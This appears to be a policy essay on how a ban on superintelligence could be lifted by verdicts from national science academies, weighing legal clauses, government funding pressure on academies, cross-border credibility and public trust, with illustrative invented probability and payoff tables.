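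The automatic clause could endanger the ban. A developer facing prosecution might argue that the clause was unconstitutional and that Congress would not have passed the ban without a way to end it. If a court agreed, it could strike down the whole law before any academy had reached a verdict. Congress could reduce this risk by stating that the rest of the law would survive without the clause. It could avoid the problem by requiring approval from a Secretary who was free to refuse. If the law obliged the Secretary to approve, the academy would still be making the decision.

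The automatic clause would also put the most political pressure on the academy. A committee of 15 and the officials who approve its report could end a ban that Congress had passed, so companies and campaigners would have strong reasons to investigate, flatter or threaten them. Under 5 U.S.C. 1014, an agency cannot use a report from a committee that broke the openness rules, but that rule might not apply to an automatic clause, because no agency would be using the report.

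Under the duty of consistency, developers would still need a favourable finding, but opponents of lifting the ban could appeal to the Secretary as well. The duty to consider would move most of the pressure to the Secretary, whom Congress can question and the President can dismiss. But a Secretary determined to lift the ban could do so against the academy's advice, after publishing a plausible explanation.

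Each of these clauses would need to cover the case where the academy declines to answer because it thinks the evidence is too thin. As drafted, all three would keep the ban in place if no report arrived. A clause that ended the ban if the academy missed a deadline would be reckless, since the Yucca Mountain report arrived more than a year late. If the academy reported that the evidence was insufficient, the ban would also stay in place under the duty of consistency and the automatic clause, but a Secretary who only had to consider the report could still overrule it.

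Under the Agent Orange Act, if the Secretary and the academy could not agree on terms within two months, the Secretary had to seek an agreement with another nonprofit scientific organisation of comparable expertise and objectivity. The Act required terms "acceptable to the Secretary", so an official who expected an unwelcome answer could have rejected the academy's terms and looked for a friendlier body. A ban should name the substitute in advance and let it act only after the academy has refused in writing.

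The duty of consistency is the best of the three for an American ban, combined with the Agent Orange Act's 60-day deadline and published reasons. Both the academy and the Secretary would then have to approve before anyone could build a superintelligence, and the Secretary would have to explain a refusal as well as an approval. Developers would complain, reasonably, that a Secretary could refuse for purely political reasons. To address this, the law could require Congress to vote on any refusal that followed a favourable academy verdict.

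### How British law would differ

Britain has no equivalent of the private nondelegation doctrine, and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament could therefore pass a law that ended a ban once the Royal Society published a particular finding. The Society's use of that power would probably be subject to judicial review, because British courts can review private bodies that perform public functions. Judges could ask whether the Society had followed a fair procedure and interpreted the statute correctly, but would be reluctant to second-guess its science.

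A duty to consider would fit British practice better. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must take into account an independent committee's advice when they set limits on national emissions, and must publish their reasons if they choose a different level from the one it recommends. Parliament could also impose a duty of consistency, but it would be less secure than in the United States. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so a minister who disliked the Royal Society's answer could often get the law changed within months.

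## How far academies depend on their governments

Even a government that has to respect an academy's verdict on superintelligence can put pressure on the people who will write it. It can cut the academy's budget, choose its leaders or investigate it afterwards. Academies are exposed to this pressure in four ways:

1. The academy may be a private body or part of the state.
2. The government may control a large share of its income, and may be able to withdraw it quickly.
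3. Its own members or the government may choose its leaders.
4. It may or may not be free to study a question nobody asked and publish an answer the government dislikes.

An academy can be independent in one of these respects and dependent in another, as the table shows for five academies in four countries.

| Academy | Legal status | Main source of money | Who chooses the leaders | Unwelcome findings |
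|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences | private, with a federal charter | federal contracts and grants | members | publishes them, and has faced retaliation |
| Royal Society | charity, with a royal charter | government grants | Fellows | publishes them |
| Leopoldina (Germany) | private association | federal and state governments | its own senate | free to publish them |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | state institution | the state | the government, with Communist Party approval | mostly advises officials in private |
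| Chinese Academy of Engineering | state institution | the state | members formally, with Party approval | mostly advises officials in private |

### Federal money at the National Academies

The NAS is legally private but relies heavily on federal money. The National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Energy are the main funders of the work done directly by the NAS's operating arm, the National Research Council, according to Zhang's *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (2026). The federal money comes in individual awards, so agencies can reduce it without a new law.

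In 2025 the council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000, Zhang reports. It merged five divisions into two centres, and Mervis (2025) reported in *U.S. National Academies adopts new business model to weather a financial storm* that up to a fifth of its advisory boards might be eliminated. The council's spending fell by 8%, from $205 million to $189 million. Spending on its own work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%, while the money it mostly passes on to others, for example as fellowships, rose by 12%. The cuts therefore fell on the part of the organisation that would produce a safety verdict.

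The Academies' financial trouble is only partly political. They had already run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, according to *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025). The council spent 27% less money from the National Science Foundation and 20% less from NASA than in 2024, but 10% more from the Department of Energy. A spokesperson warned that one year's spending is a poor measure of cancelled awards, because many awards last several years. The NAS ended 2025 with a surplus of $3.6 million, after freezing hiring, attracting more donations and collecting almost four times as much in membership dues.

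The cuts have also affected studies that private donors pay for. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of the Academies' current studies, told Zhang that their leaders had tried to keep a low profile to avoid provoking the administration, but that this had done nothing to limit its attacks on science. An academy trying to avoid notice is unlikely to volunteer for a study of superintelligence that the government does not want.

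### The climate review that no agency requested

In 2025 the National Academies volunteered for an unwelcome study. The Environmental Protection Agency had found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for its climate rules. On 29 July 2025 the agency proposed to rescind the finding. It cited a report whose five authors, picked by the energy secretary, doubted the leading assessments of climate change.

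Nine days later the National Academies announced their own review of the evidence. Two of the NAS's endowments paid for it, which speakers at the report's release said was meant to ensure independence (Zhang, 2025, *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*). The committee published its report on 17 September, five days before the EPA stopped taking public comments. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute" (National Academies, 2025).

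The study took 41 days from announcement to publication, compared with the usual six months to two years. Having no sponsor to negotiate with must have saved time, but the committee also saved time by drawing on decades of published climate assessments. A committee on superintelligence would have nothing comparable.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. But in its final rule it backed away from disputing climate science and argued instead that it lacked the legal authority to regulate and that cutting American emissions would be futile (Guillén, 2026, *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*). The review may have contributed to this change, but the agency also faced other criticism. More than 85 scientists had contributed to a line-by-line critique of the five authors' report, and two environmental groups had sued over how the energy department produced it.

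James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, began investigating the review two weeks before it came out. The committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025) complained that no government agency appeared to have asked for the review. After receiving nearly 1,500 pages of documents, Comer (2026), in *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin*, accused the academy of designing a biased study to help opponents of the repeal in court.

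Some of Comer's evidence is weak. He writes that the academy announced its conclusion when it launched the review, but he cites the press release of 17 September, which accompanied the finished report. An email of 31 July is stronger evidence. In it Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, told a donor that the EPA was relying on a "very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". The president has the final say over who sits on the academy's study committees, and McNutt had already taken a side. The academy also kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of concerns about bias, and then chose her to review its draft.

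Comer does not identify a scientific error in the review, so McNutt may have been right even if she was biased. But anyone who disliked a safety verdict could search an academy's emails in the same way, and the heads of academies probably have opinions about superintelligence too.

The academy has refused to hand over minutes of closed meetings and staff discussions of members' possible conflicts of interest, citing privilege and the First Amendment. Comer replied that Congress created the academy and may see any of its internal documents, and he threatened to compel it to produce them. If he succeeds, future committee members could not count on their deliberations staying private.

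### The threat to cut off all federal funding

The National Academies used their endowments to fund the climate review so that it would not depend on a sponsor, but their other work was still exposed to retaliation. On 19 July 2026, President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*. Debarment would make them ineligible for new federal contracts and grants.

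Trump's complaint was about a different document, the chapter on climate science in a reference manual for federal judges. The Academies produce the manual with the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. The center dropped the chapter in early 2026 after 27 Republican state attorneys general called it biased against fossil fuel companies, but McNutt kept it on the Academies' website. On 7 August, 19 days after Trump's order, the academy took it down under its new president, Neil Shubin. The National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) said that an independent review would examine how the chapter was produced, not whether climate science was valid. That month, the Academies also hired a lobbying firm led by a former Republican senator.

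There may have been good grounds for a review. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) writes in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* that more than 40% of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme weather was copied from an article whose lead author was Michael Burger. Burger is affiliated with a law firm that represents cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies, and Pielke calls him a ghost author of the chapter. Mogensen reports in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual* that Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, the chapter's named authors, told earlier critics that scientists and judges had reviewed it extensively.

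But Pielke had first published this charge in March, and the academy acted only after the president threatened its funding. The change of leadership could also explain the timing. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more, and they would have the same difficulty if an academy withdrew or softened a verdict on superintelligence after a threat.

The dispute over debarment was still unresolved in late September. The lawyer David Robbins said in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that such cases get complicated when a president offers what looks like a conclusion.

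Pressure can also change who serves. A member of a committee on how climate change affects extreme weather resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the administration would attack the panel, according to Zhang. The Academies removed another member on the same day that an oil industry blog criticised her for saying that such research has a role in lawsuits. She worked on climate litigation for a campaigning organisation, so they may have had a good reason to remove her. A superintelligence committee will lose some of the experts it most needs if only people indifferent to such attacks will serve on it.

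### The Royal Society and Elon Musk

The Royal Society is a charity whose Fellows elect its president and Council, but government grants supply more than half of its income in a typical year. The Society passes most of this money on to researchers as fellowships and grants, so a minister who cut the funding would mainly hurt young scientists, whom the Society would be very reluctant to put at risk.

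The Royal Society's government funding comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry and runs the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models, sometimes before companies release them, and has evidence that a working group on superintelligence would want to see. The same department could therefore be the Society's main funder, its best source of evidence and an interested party.

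The Society does publish things that governments dislike. It has repeatedly criticised the cost of British visas for foreign researchers. In May 2020 a group it had convened recommended face coverings a week before the government advised people in England to wear them. These were useful tests of its freedom, but the government had far less at stake than it would in a decision about superintelligence.

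The dispute over Elon Musk tested whether the Royal Society would confront a powerful Fellow. Musk became a Fellow in 2018 for his work on rockets and electric cars, and later founded xAI, a frontier AI developer. In August 2024, 74 Fellows questioned whether he was fit to remain one after he posted inflammatory comments about riots in Britain. The Society took legal advice and concluded that he had not broken its code of conduct. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop resigned her fellowship in protest that November. In February 2025 more than 3,000 scientists signed an open letter by the biologist Stephen Curry objecting to Musk's part in the Trump administration's cuts to American research. Geoffrey Hinton called for Musk's expulsion.

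The Society held a meeting of Fellows in March 2025 but took no disciplinary action. Its leaders argued that judging Fellows' political views and actions could do more harm than good. This is a reasonable position, because a society that can expel people for their politics would soon face demands to expel others. Critics replied that the code of conduct requires Fellows to avoid damaging the Society's mission, and that someone who helps dismantle research agencies is doing more than expressing an opinion.

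The case shows little about how the Society would judge Musk's company. The complaints were mostly about his statements and his work for the government. Fellows have no right to sit on a working group or see its draft, and Musk has only one of well over a thousand votes in elections to the Council, which approves major reports. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is also a Fellow, so an unfavourable verdict would displease at least two prominent people in the Society whatever it did about Musk. Still, the Society was slow to act against Musk when thousands of scientists asked it to. It should decide in advance that Fellows who own or run AI companies will take no part in approving a safety verdict.

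### The Leopoldina and the winter lockdown

The Leopoldina, in Halle, dates from 1652 but became Germany's national academy only in 2008. It is a private association whose members choose new members. The federal government pays 80% of its core budget and the state of Saxony-Anhalt pays the rest. This money is a regular grant, so the academy does not have to win it study by study as the National Academies do, but it has few other sources of income.

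On 8 December 2020, as COVID-19 deaths were rising, the Leopoldina published a short statement calling for a strict lockdown over Christmas and the New Year. The academy wrote that using a lockdown to cut infections quickly was absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who wanted tighter restrictions than some state leaders, cited the statement in parliament the next day. On 13 December the federal and state governments agreed on a lockdown that began three days later.

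The philosopher of science Michael Esfeld, a member of the Leopoldina, wrote to its president on the day of publication asking him to withdraw the statement. He objected that scientists disagreed about lockdowns and that the academy was using its authority to present one political option as the only scientific one. Supporters could answer that hospitals were filling up and that a long report would have come too late to prevent the deaths.

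Esfeld was right to object to the word "necessary". Scientists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but whether that was worth closing schools and shops was a judgment about acceptable risk. This doesn't show that the government dictated the advice. The scientists who wrote the statement probably believed it, and an academy that always contradicted its funder would be no more reliable than one that always agreed. But the statement was so short and so useful to the chancellor that readers had little reason to dismiss the suspicion of government influence.

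Germany's government adopted a policy within a week of the Leopoldina's advice, while the US government went ahead with a repeal despite the National Academies' climate review. A government is more likely to listen to an academy it has close ties with, at least when it already leans towards the academy's view.

### The Chinese academies

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is part of the state and answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. It honours and consults leading scientists, and it also runs more than 100 research institutes with tens of thousands of employees. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, founded in 1994, also answers to the State Council, but it mainly elects members and gives advice. In both academies, existing members elect new ones.

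In China, the Communist Party has a leadership group inside each national academy. Hou Jianguo, who became president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2020, also headed its Party group. Much of the academies' advice goes to officials privately. Members may be able to speak more frankly this way than in a published report, but outsiders cannot see whether they do.

Some members have nevertheless spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Andrew Yao, a member of the Academy of Sciences, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* article he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and others, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Gao Wen, a member of the Academy of Engineering, directs a state-backed laboratory that trains large models. In 2021 he co-wrote an article in that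 academy's journal on the safety risks of AI with general intelligence.

Yao and Gao wrote as individual scientists, and neither article committed an academy to a position. They also did not contradict their government, whose AI safety guidelines, revised in 2025, include the risk of losing control. Their statements are good evidence that a Chinese committee could include people who take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that it could publish a finding the leadership did not want.

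### What each government would want a verdict to say

What a government wanted would depend mostly on the position of its own companies. The following are guesses about governments' interests, which a new government or a frightening accident could change.

- The United States is home to most of the leading developers and would gain the most money and military power from a favourable verdict. It would want an unfavourable one if it feared that a rival would benefit more from lifting the ban.
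- Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters but depends on American companies for investment and on the American government for security. It would probably want a verdict that agreed with Washington's.
- Germany has no developer among the leaders, so it would lose less than the others if the ban continued. It might welcome a cautious verdict, especially if the alternative was to depend on foreign superintelligence.
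- China would benefit from a finding that nobody was ready if its developers were behind, because a ban that others obeyed would give them time to catch up. If they were ahead, it would want the opposite.

A verdict is more convincing when it goes against the government's wishes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks an alignment method is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An academy that judges freely is right 90% of the time in either case. A second academy has a government that wants to hear "safe", and it gives in half the time and judges as well as the first academy otherwise. If the second academy says "safe", the reader should be only about 63% confident that the method is safe, but if it says "unsafe", the reader should be 90% confident that the method is unsafe.

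| Verdict | Chance that it is right, from the free academy | Chance that it is right, from the dependent academy |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 90% | 63% |
| unsafe | 90% | 90% |

The dependent academy would call a safe method safe 95% of the time and an unsafe one safe 55% of the time, so its approval is weak evidence. Its warning is as strong as the free academy's, because it never issues one to please the government. A dependent academy can therefore still be useful for its warnings, but nobody should lift a ban because it approves. This calculation only works if readers know what the government wants, which may be harder to find out if the government deliberates in secret.

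### How much distance an academy needs

Academies have a stronger reason to stay close to government when they judge superintelligence than when they judge climate change. Anyone can download climate data, but a committee judging a superintelligence would need classified reports and perhaps the results of a government's own tests. Without evidence, even a fully independent academy could report only that it did not know whether the system was safe. Officials are more likely to share evidence with a body they know, and to act on a finding they helped to commission.

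An academy's closeness to its government is dangerous mainly when the government can punish it for a particular answer. A legislature could reduce that danger without cutting the academy off from officials by funding a standing committee ten years in advance, so that no minister could withhold the next instalment. The British government has funded long-term research fellowships at the Royal Society in a similar way, with a single commitment of £250 million. The law could also forbid agencies from cancelling the academy's other contracts, or denying it new ones, because of its verdict on safety.

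The second protection matters more for the National Academies, because the government has far more leverage through their other contracts than through the budget of one study. But it would be difficult to enforce, because an agency that wanted revenge could cite poor performance or a change in priorities, and the academy would have to prove the real motive in court. Congress could make evasion harder by requiring agencies to report every academy contract they ended within two years of a verdict and explain why. A later Congress could still repeal the protection, so the academy should also have enough savings to finish the study if all its federal money stopped.

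## Whether one country's academy would be believed in another

American law can make a federal agency respect the National Academy of Sciences' findings, but it cannot make Beijing or Brussels do so. A safety verdict could have three effects abroad:

1. other scientists accept the finding;
2. other governments cite it;
3. other governments change what they permit.

If several countries had jointly banned superintelligence, lifting the ban by agreement would require their governments to change what they permit. On climate change and engineered crops, scientists in many countries accepted the academies' findings, but their governments' policies changed slowly or not at all.

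### Climate change in 2005

In June 2005, a month before the G8 leaders met at Gleneagles in Scotland, 11 national academies published a joint statement on climate change. The signatories were the academies of the eight G8 members and of Brazil, China and India (Royal Society, *Clear science demands prompt action on climate change say G8 science academies*, 2005). They asked the leaders to acknowledge that the threat was clear and increasing, and to launch an international study of targets for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere (Royal Society, *Global response to climate change*, 2005).

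Scientists readily accepted the finding. The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in *CAS joins science academies across the world in urging world leaders* (2005) that its president, Lu Yongxiang, had signed the statement in person. The American Meteorological Society endorsed it within a month.

At Gleneagles the leaders called climate change a serious long-term challenge and agreed that they knew enough to start acting, but they set no targets for emissions. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of rich countries, and China and India accepted no limits either. Three years after Gleneagles, Joint Science Academies (2008) wrote that "a step-change in our response is needed". China's carbon dioxide emissions roughly doubled in the two decades after Lu signed.

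The academies may have influenced governments more slowly. In 2015 nearly every government joined the Paris Agreement and set itself a target, though nobody can tell how much the joint statements contributed. A ten-year delay in acting on the academies' finding would do little harm if they had found superintelligence safe, since the ban would only last longer, but it could be disastrous if they had found it unsafe and some governments had not yet banned it.

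### Engineered crops in Europe

In 1987, the US National Academy of Sciences found no evidence of unique hazards in moving genes between species. Three years later, the European Community adopted a law that required special approval for releasing any genetically engineered organism, whatever its traits. The law treated genetic engineering itself as a reason for caution, a view the American finding did not support.

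European scientists often agreed more with the American academy than with their own governments. In 2013 the European Academies' Science Advisory Council, a joint body of national academies in the European Union (EU), advised the EU to regulate a crop's traits rather than the method that produced it. In 2015 the EU instead gave each member state the right to ban farmers from growing an engineered crop that had passed the EU's safety assessment. A government could justify a ban by citing land use, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen of the 28 members soon used this right.

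The American academies' reassuring 2016 report on genetically engineered crops did not lead European farmers to grow more kinds of them. They grow only one, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. Yet the EU imports large amounts of engineered soy for animal feed, after its own food safety authority has assessed it. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants, but crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the older law.

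A European government that distrusts American maize can refuse to let farmers plant it, but refusing to build a superintelligence at home would not protect its citizens from an uncontrollable one built abroad. Foreign governments would therefore have a much stronger reason to demand a part in judging whether superintelligence is safe.

### When a rival would believe the answer

Climate data were public, and no signatory country's companies stood to gain a decisive lead from the academies' joint statement. A verdict on whether superintelligence is safe would rest partly on secret evidence, and it might come from the academy of a country that leads in AI. A finding of "safe" would then favour that country's own companies, and a finding of "unsafe" could look like an attempt to hold back their foreign competitors.

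China has already rejected an American proposal for making AI safer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a worldwide AI slowdown in an essay that also urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that the industry analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Beijing rejected this remedy from a competitor even though it took the danger seriously and had just issued an updated framework of its own on AI risks, according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026).

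A simple game shows when such suspicion is reasonable. Suppose countries A and B both obey a ban on superintelligence that ends only if both agree. A's academy rules on a new alignment method, and B decides how to respond. If the ban ends, one country's companies will build superintelligence first, and both governments know which country that is. The payoffs below are invented and are relative to keeping the ban.

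| Outcome | Country that builds first | Other country |
|---|---|---|
| the ban stays | 0 | 0 |
| superintelligence without a catastrophe | +10 | +1 |
| catastrophe | −100 | −100 |

Country A, which would build first, gains on average from ending the ban if the risk of catastrophe is below about 9.1% (10/110). Country B gains only if the risk is below about 1% (1/101). Before the verdict, B considers every risk from 0 to 10% equally likely. B knows that A's academy knows the true risk but serves its government's interests, so it answers "safe" whenever ending the ban would benefit A and "unsafe" otherwise.

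| Who would build first | Verdict | Risk that the verdict implies | B's limit | What B prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0 to 9.1%, average 4.5% | 1% | keep the ban |
| A | unsafe | 9.1% to 10%, average 9.5% | 1% | keep the ban |
| B | safe | 0 to 1%, average 0.5% | 9.1% | end the ban |
| B | unsafe | 1% to 10%, average 5.5% | 9.1% | end the ban |

If country A would build superintelligence first, country B should believe a verdict of "unsafe" from A, because A gives up its lead by announcing it. B should not act on a verdict of "safe", because the average risk after that verdict is still more than four times B's limit. If B would build first, it should believe "safe" but discount "unsafe", because A would announce "unsafe" even at risks that B was willing to take.

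An "unsafe" verdict from the leading country's academy is convincing only if the resulting ban stops that country's own companies. If they could carry on in secret, their country would lose nothing by the verdict and might delay its rivals. Inspectors who could detect secret projects would therefore make the academy more believable and the ban more effective.

The game assumes that both governments know who would win, but the race may be too close for that. Qi cites a 2026 Stanford index that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If each country expected to build first, both would have a limit of 9.1%, and they would easily agree to end the ban. Their agreement would reflect overconfidence about the race and would not make the method any safer.

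An academy that B trusted to ignore A's interests could do better by publishing its estimate. If the academy estimated the risk at 0.5%, both countries would gain from ending the ban. But suppose B expected A to dominate it afterwards, so that B's payoff from a superintelligence without a catastrophe was −5 instead of +1. B would then refuse to end the ban at any level of risk, even if its scientists fully accepted the report.

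Sharing the gains would help more than a better report. If the two countries split the total of 11 equally, each would have a risk limit of about 5.2%. A's academy would say "safe" only below that limit, and the average risk when it did would be 2.6%. B could then accept the verdict even though the academy still served A. Only the governments could make this deal, and B would have to trust A to keep it.

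### Verdicts from more than one academy

Two Chinese experts, neither speaking for the government, have described what kind of assessment might be acceptable. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours exchanges on how to evaluate models but rejects risk-assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and talks on terminology.

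Parallel studies would fit these suggestions well. The American and Chinese academies would each appoint a committee to answer the same statement of task. Each committee could read its own government's secrets, which the other country's experts would never see. If the two governments wanted opposite answers, agreement between their academies would be strong evidence for the shared conclusion.

The shared task would need careful wording because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one committee might include theft of the system and the other leave it out. The US National Academy of Sciences has experience with this problem. Its arms-control committee began talks with Chinese scientists in 1988, and the two sides published a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008.

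A joint committee, like the genome-editing commission, would let experts from both countries challenge each other's reasoning before either side had committed to a conclusion. But it could examine only what each government and its companies were willing to show a rival. Its members might also agree on vague wording to avoid a split along national lines.

Under a concurrence rule, the ban would end only if several academies separately found that superintelligence was safe. Suppose each academy is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the others'.

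| Rule | Chance of approving a safe method | Chance of approving an unsafe method |
|---|---|---|
| one academy | 90% | 10% |
| both of two | 81% | 1% |
| all of five | 59% | 0.001% |
| at least four of five | 92% | 0.05% |
| all of eleven | 31% | practically 0 |

The last column is too optimistic, because academies would often rely on the same tests. If there were a 2% chance that a shared flaw made an unsafe method look safe to every academy, adding more academies would not reduce the chance of a wrong approval below 2%.

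Requiring every academy to agree also gives each one a veto. An academy might use it honestly, because its experts were more cautious than the others. But a government whose companies were behind could tell its academy to refuse until they caught up, or trade the academy's approval for access to advanced chips. Requiring only four of five academies to agree would prevent any single one from blocking the verdict. If the outvoted academy were Chinese or American, however, a government capable of building superintelligence might ignore the verdict because its own scientists had rejected it.

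A workable rule would require the American and Chinese academies to agree, along with two of three others chosen in advance from countries without a leading developer. This gives the American and Chinese academies a veto each, which their governments would have in practice anyway. An academy that refused should have to state what evidence would change its answer, so the others could tell a scientific objection from a political one. The academies should agree only on an estimate of the risk and let each government decide how much risk to accept.

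The vetoes would do little harm if keeping the ban were safe, but if someone were evading the ban, a secret project could cause the catastrophe while the academies argued.

### The bodies that already exist

The InterAcademy Partnership, the largest inter-academy body, is a network of 153 academies that includes those of the United States and China. It releases a statement once a majority of its members have endorsed it, according to its *Statements*. Each academy has one vote under its *STATUTES v. III* (2021), so 77 academies could endorse a statement on superintelligence over the objections of both the American and Chinese academies. The statement would show wide support among scientists but would have little influence on the two governments that mattered most.

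The InterAcademy Partnership can also appoint expert panels, but its safeguards against conflicts of interest are weaker than those of the US National Academies. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026) rejects rigid standards and relies heavily on the nominating academy to check candidates for conflicts. On a superintelligence panel, each country's academy would therefore vet its own candidates for ties to that country's companies, and rival countries would suspect it of leniency.

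The InterAcademy Council, one of the Partnership's predecessors, carried out joint studies for international organisations. It had its own review process, according to the rules of procedure reprinted in the National Research Council's *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002). In 2010 the United Nations asked it to examine the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and it reported within six months. That inquiry covered the panel's procedures but not its scientific conclusions, so it was much easier than judging whether superintelligence is safe.

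The academies of the G7 countries already use a concurrence rule in practice. Each academy reviewed and approved the group's 2026 joint statements before adoption, according to the Royal Society of Canada (2026). But the group does not include China, and its members' governments are allies.

None of these arrangements appears to have produced a statement on superintelligence in 2025 or 2026. The G7 academies issued a statement on AI and society in 2019, and AI was one of their six subjects in April 2024. Their closest topic in 2025 was advanced technologies and data security. Their 2026 statements concerned the Arctic, satellite constellations and brain health (Royal Society, *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges*, 2026). The InterAcademy Partnership's summary of 2025 mentions AI only in connection with a workshop on wildfires (InterAcademy Partnership,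 2026).

American and Chinese experts talk about AI mostly through institutions other than the national academies. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run an unofficial dialogue since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that joint research on AI governance has intensified, but that the two governments are not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. The two countries renewed their official science agreement in late 2024, but it is narrower than before, according to *Shifting tech landscape* (2026) by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster.

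The two governments have since opened their own channel. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but Xinhua's account referred only to artificial intelligence. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention the academies, but the two governments could use the talks to write a shared statement of task and ask both academies to answer it.

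## Whether the public and both parties would trust the ruling

Governments could accept a safety verdict on superintelligence while many of their citizens rejected it. If most supporters of one party disbelieved the finding, the next election could reverse whatever the government had done about it. Polls on "trust in science" can measure any of three attitudes:

1. trust in scientists in general;
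2. trust in a particular academy;
3. acceptance of a particular finding.

Most surveys measure only trust in scientists in general, but a safety verdict would depend more on the other two.

### Trust in scientists

*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 American adults in October 2025. Overall, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists "to act in the best ...", with 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans saying so. The gap between the parties was wider for "a great deal" of confidence, which 44% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans chose.

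Republican confidence fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and has changed little since. The gap between the parties is wider among college graduates. Among Democrats, 56% of those with a college degree have a great deal of confidence, compared with 37% of those without one, while among Republicans the figures are 15% and 13%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,650 adults in February 2026 and found that 70% trusted scientists at least a moderate amount to act in the best interest of "people like you".

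Americans doubt scientists' motives more than their ability. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024), a paper that a National Academies council initiated, uses a 2023 survey in which 81% agreed that scientists are competent but only 42% agreed that scientists share their values. In the same survey, 70% said scientists would not publish a result that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. Many people would presumably also suspect a developer of withholding unfavourable results from its safety tests.

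A survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 found average trust in scientists of 3.62 on a five-point scale. Trust was somewhat above that average in Britain and the United States and slightly below it in Germany. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 55.6% of people in Germany agreed in September 2019 that political decisions should be based on science, and that 81% agreed in April 2020. But the 2019 survey asked about climate change and the 2020 survey about COVID-19, and the share who wanted scientists to stay out of politics also rose.

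A public that trusts science in general can still split along party lines over one institution. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) found consistently high trust in science in five Finnish surveys between 2020 and 2022. But supporters of the right-wing Finns Party were less likely than other people to trust the experts at the national health institute.

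### Trust in the National Academy of Sciences

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,650 Americans whose conclusion they would be more likely to accept if the National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed "on the causes of climate change" (*Stark Divide*, 2026). Thirty percent chose the academy and 14% chose the agency, while 20% chose neither and 36% were unsure.

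Respondents who chose one of the two bodies favored the academy by two to one, but 56% chose neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Government vs Non-Government Organizations Comparison Items* (2026) does not break down the results by party. The survey took place before President Trump threatened the Academies' federal funding in July, and the threat may have changed what his supporters and opponents think of them.

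Many people have no opinion of the National Academies because they have never heard of them. In two national surveys of Americans around May 2016, when the Academies published their report on genetically engineered crops, fewer than half of respondents had heard of the institution. Just after publication, only 18% were at least somewhat aware of the report. A verdict on superintelligence would get far more attention, so many people would form their first impression of the academy from a finding they already had feelings about.

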